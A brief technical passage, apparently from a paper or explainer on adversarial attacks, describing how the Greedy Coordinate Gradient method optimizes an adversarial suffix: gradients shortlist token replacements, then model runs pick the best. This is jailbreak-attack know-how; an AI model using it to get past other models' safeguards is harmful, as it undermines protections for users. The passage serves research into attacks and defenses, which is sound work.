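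The local Lipschitz constant depends on the suffix and its position, and the full Jacobian gives the output's sensitivity to each token. But both describe very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so they can badly underestimate its effect. Greedy coordinate gradient allows for this error by using gradients only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of them to find the one that works best.
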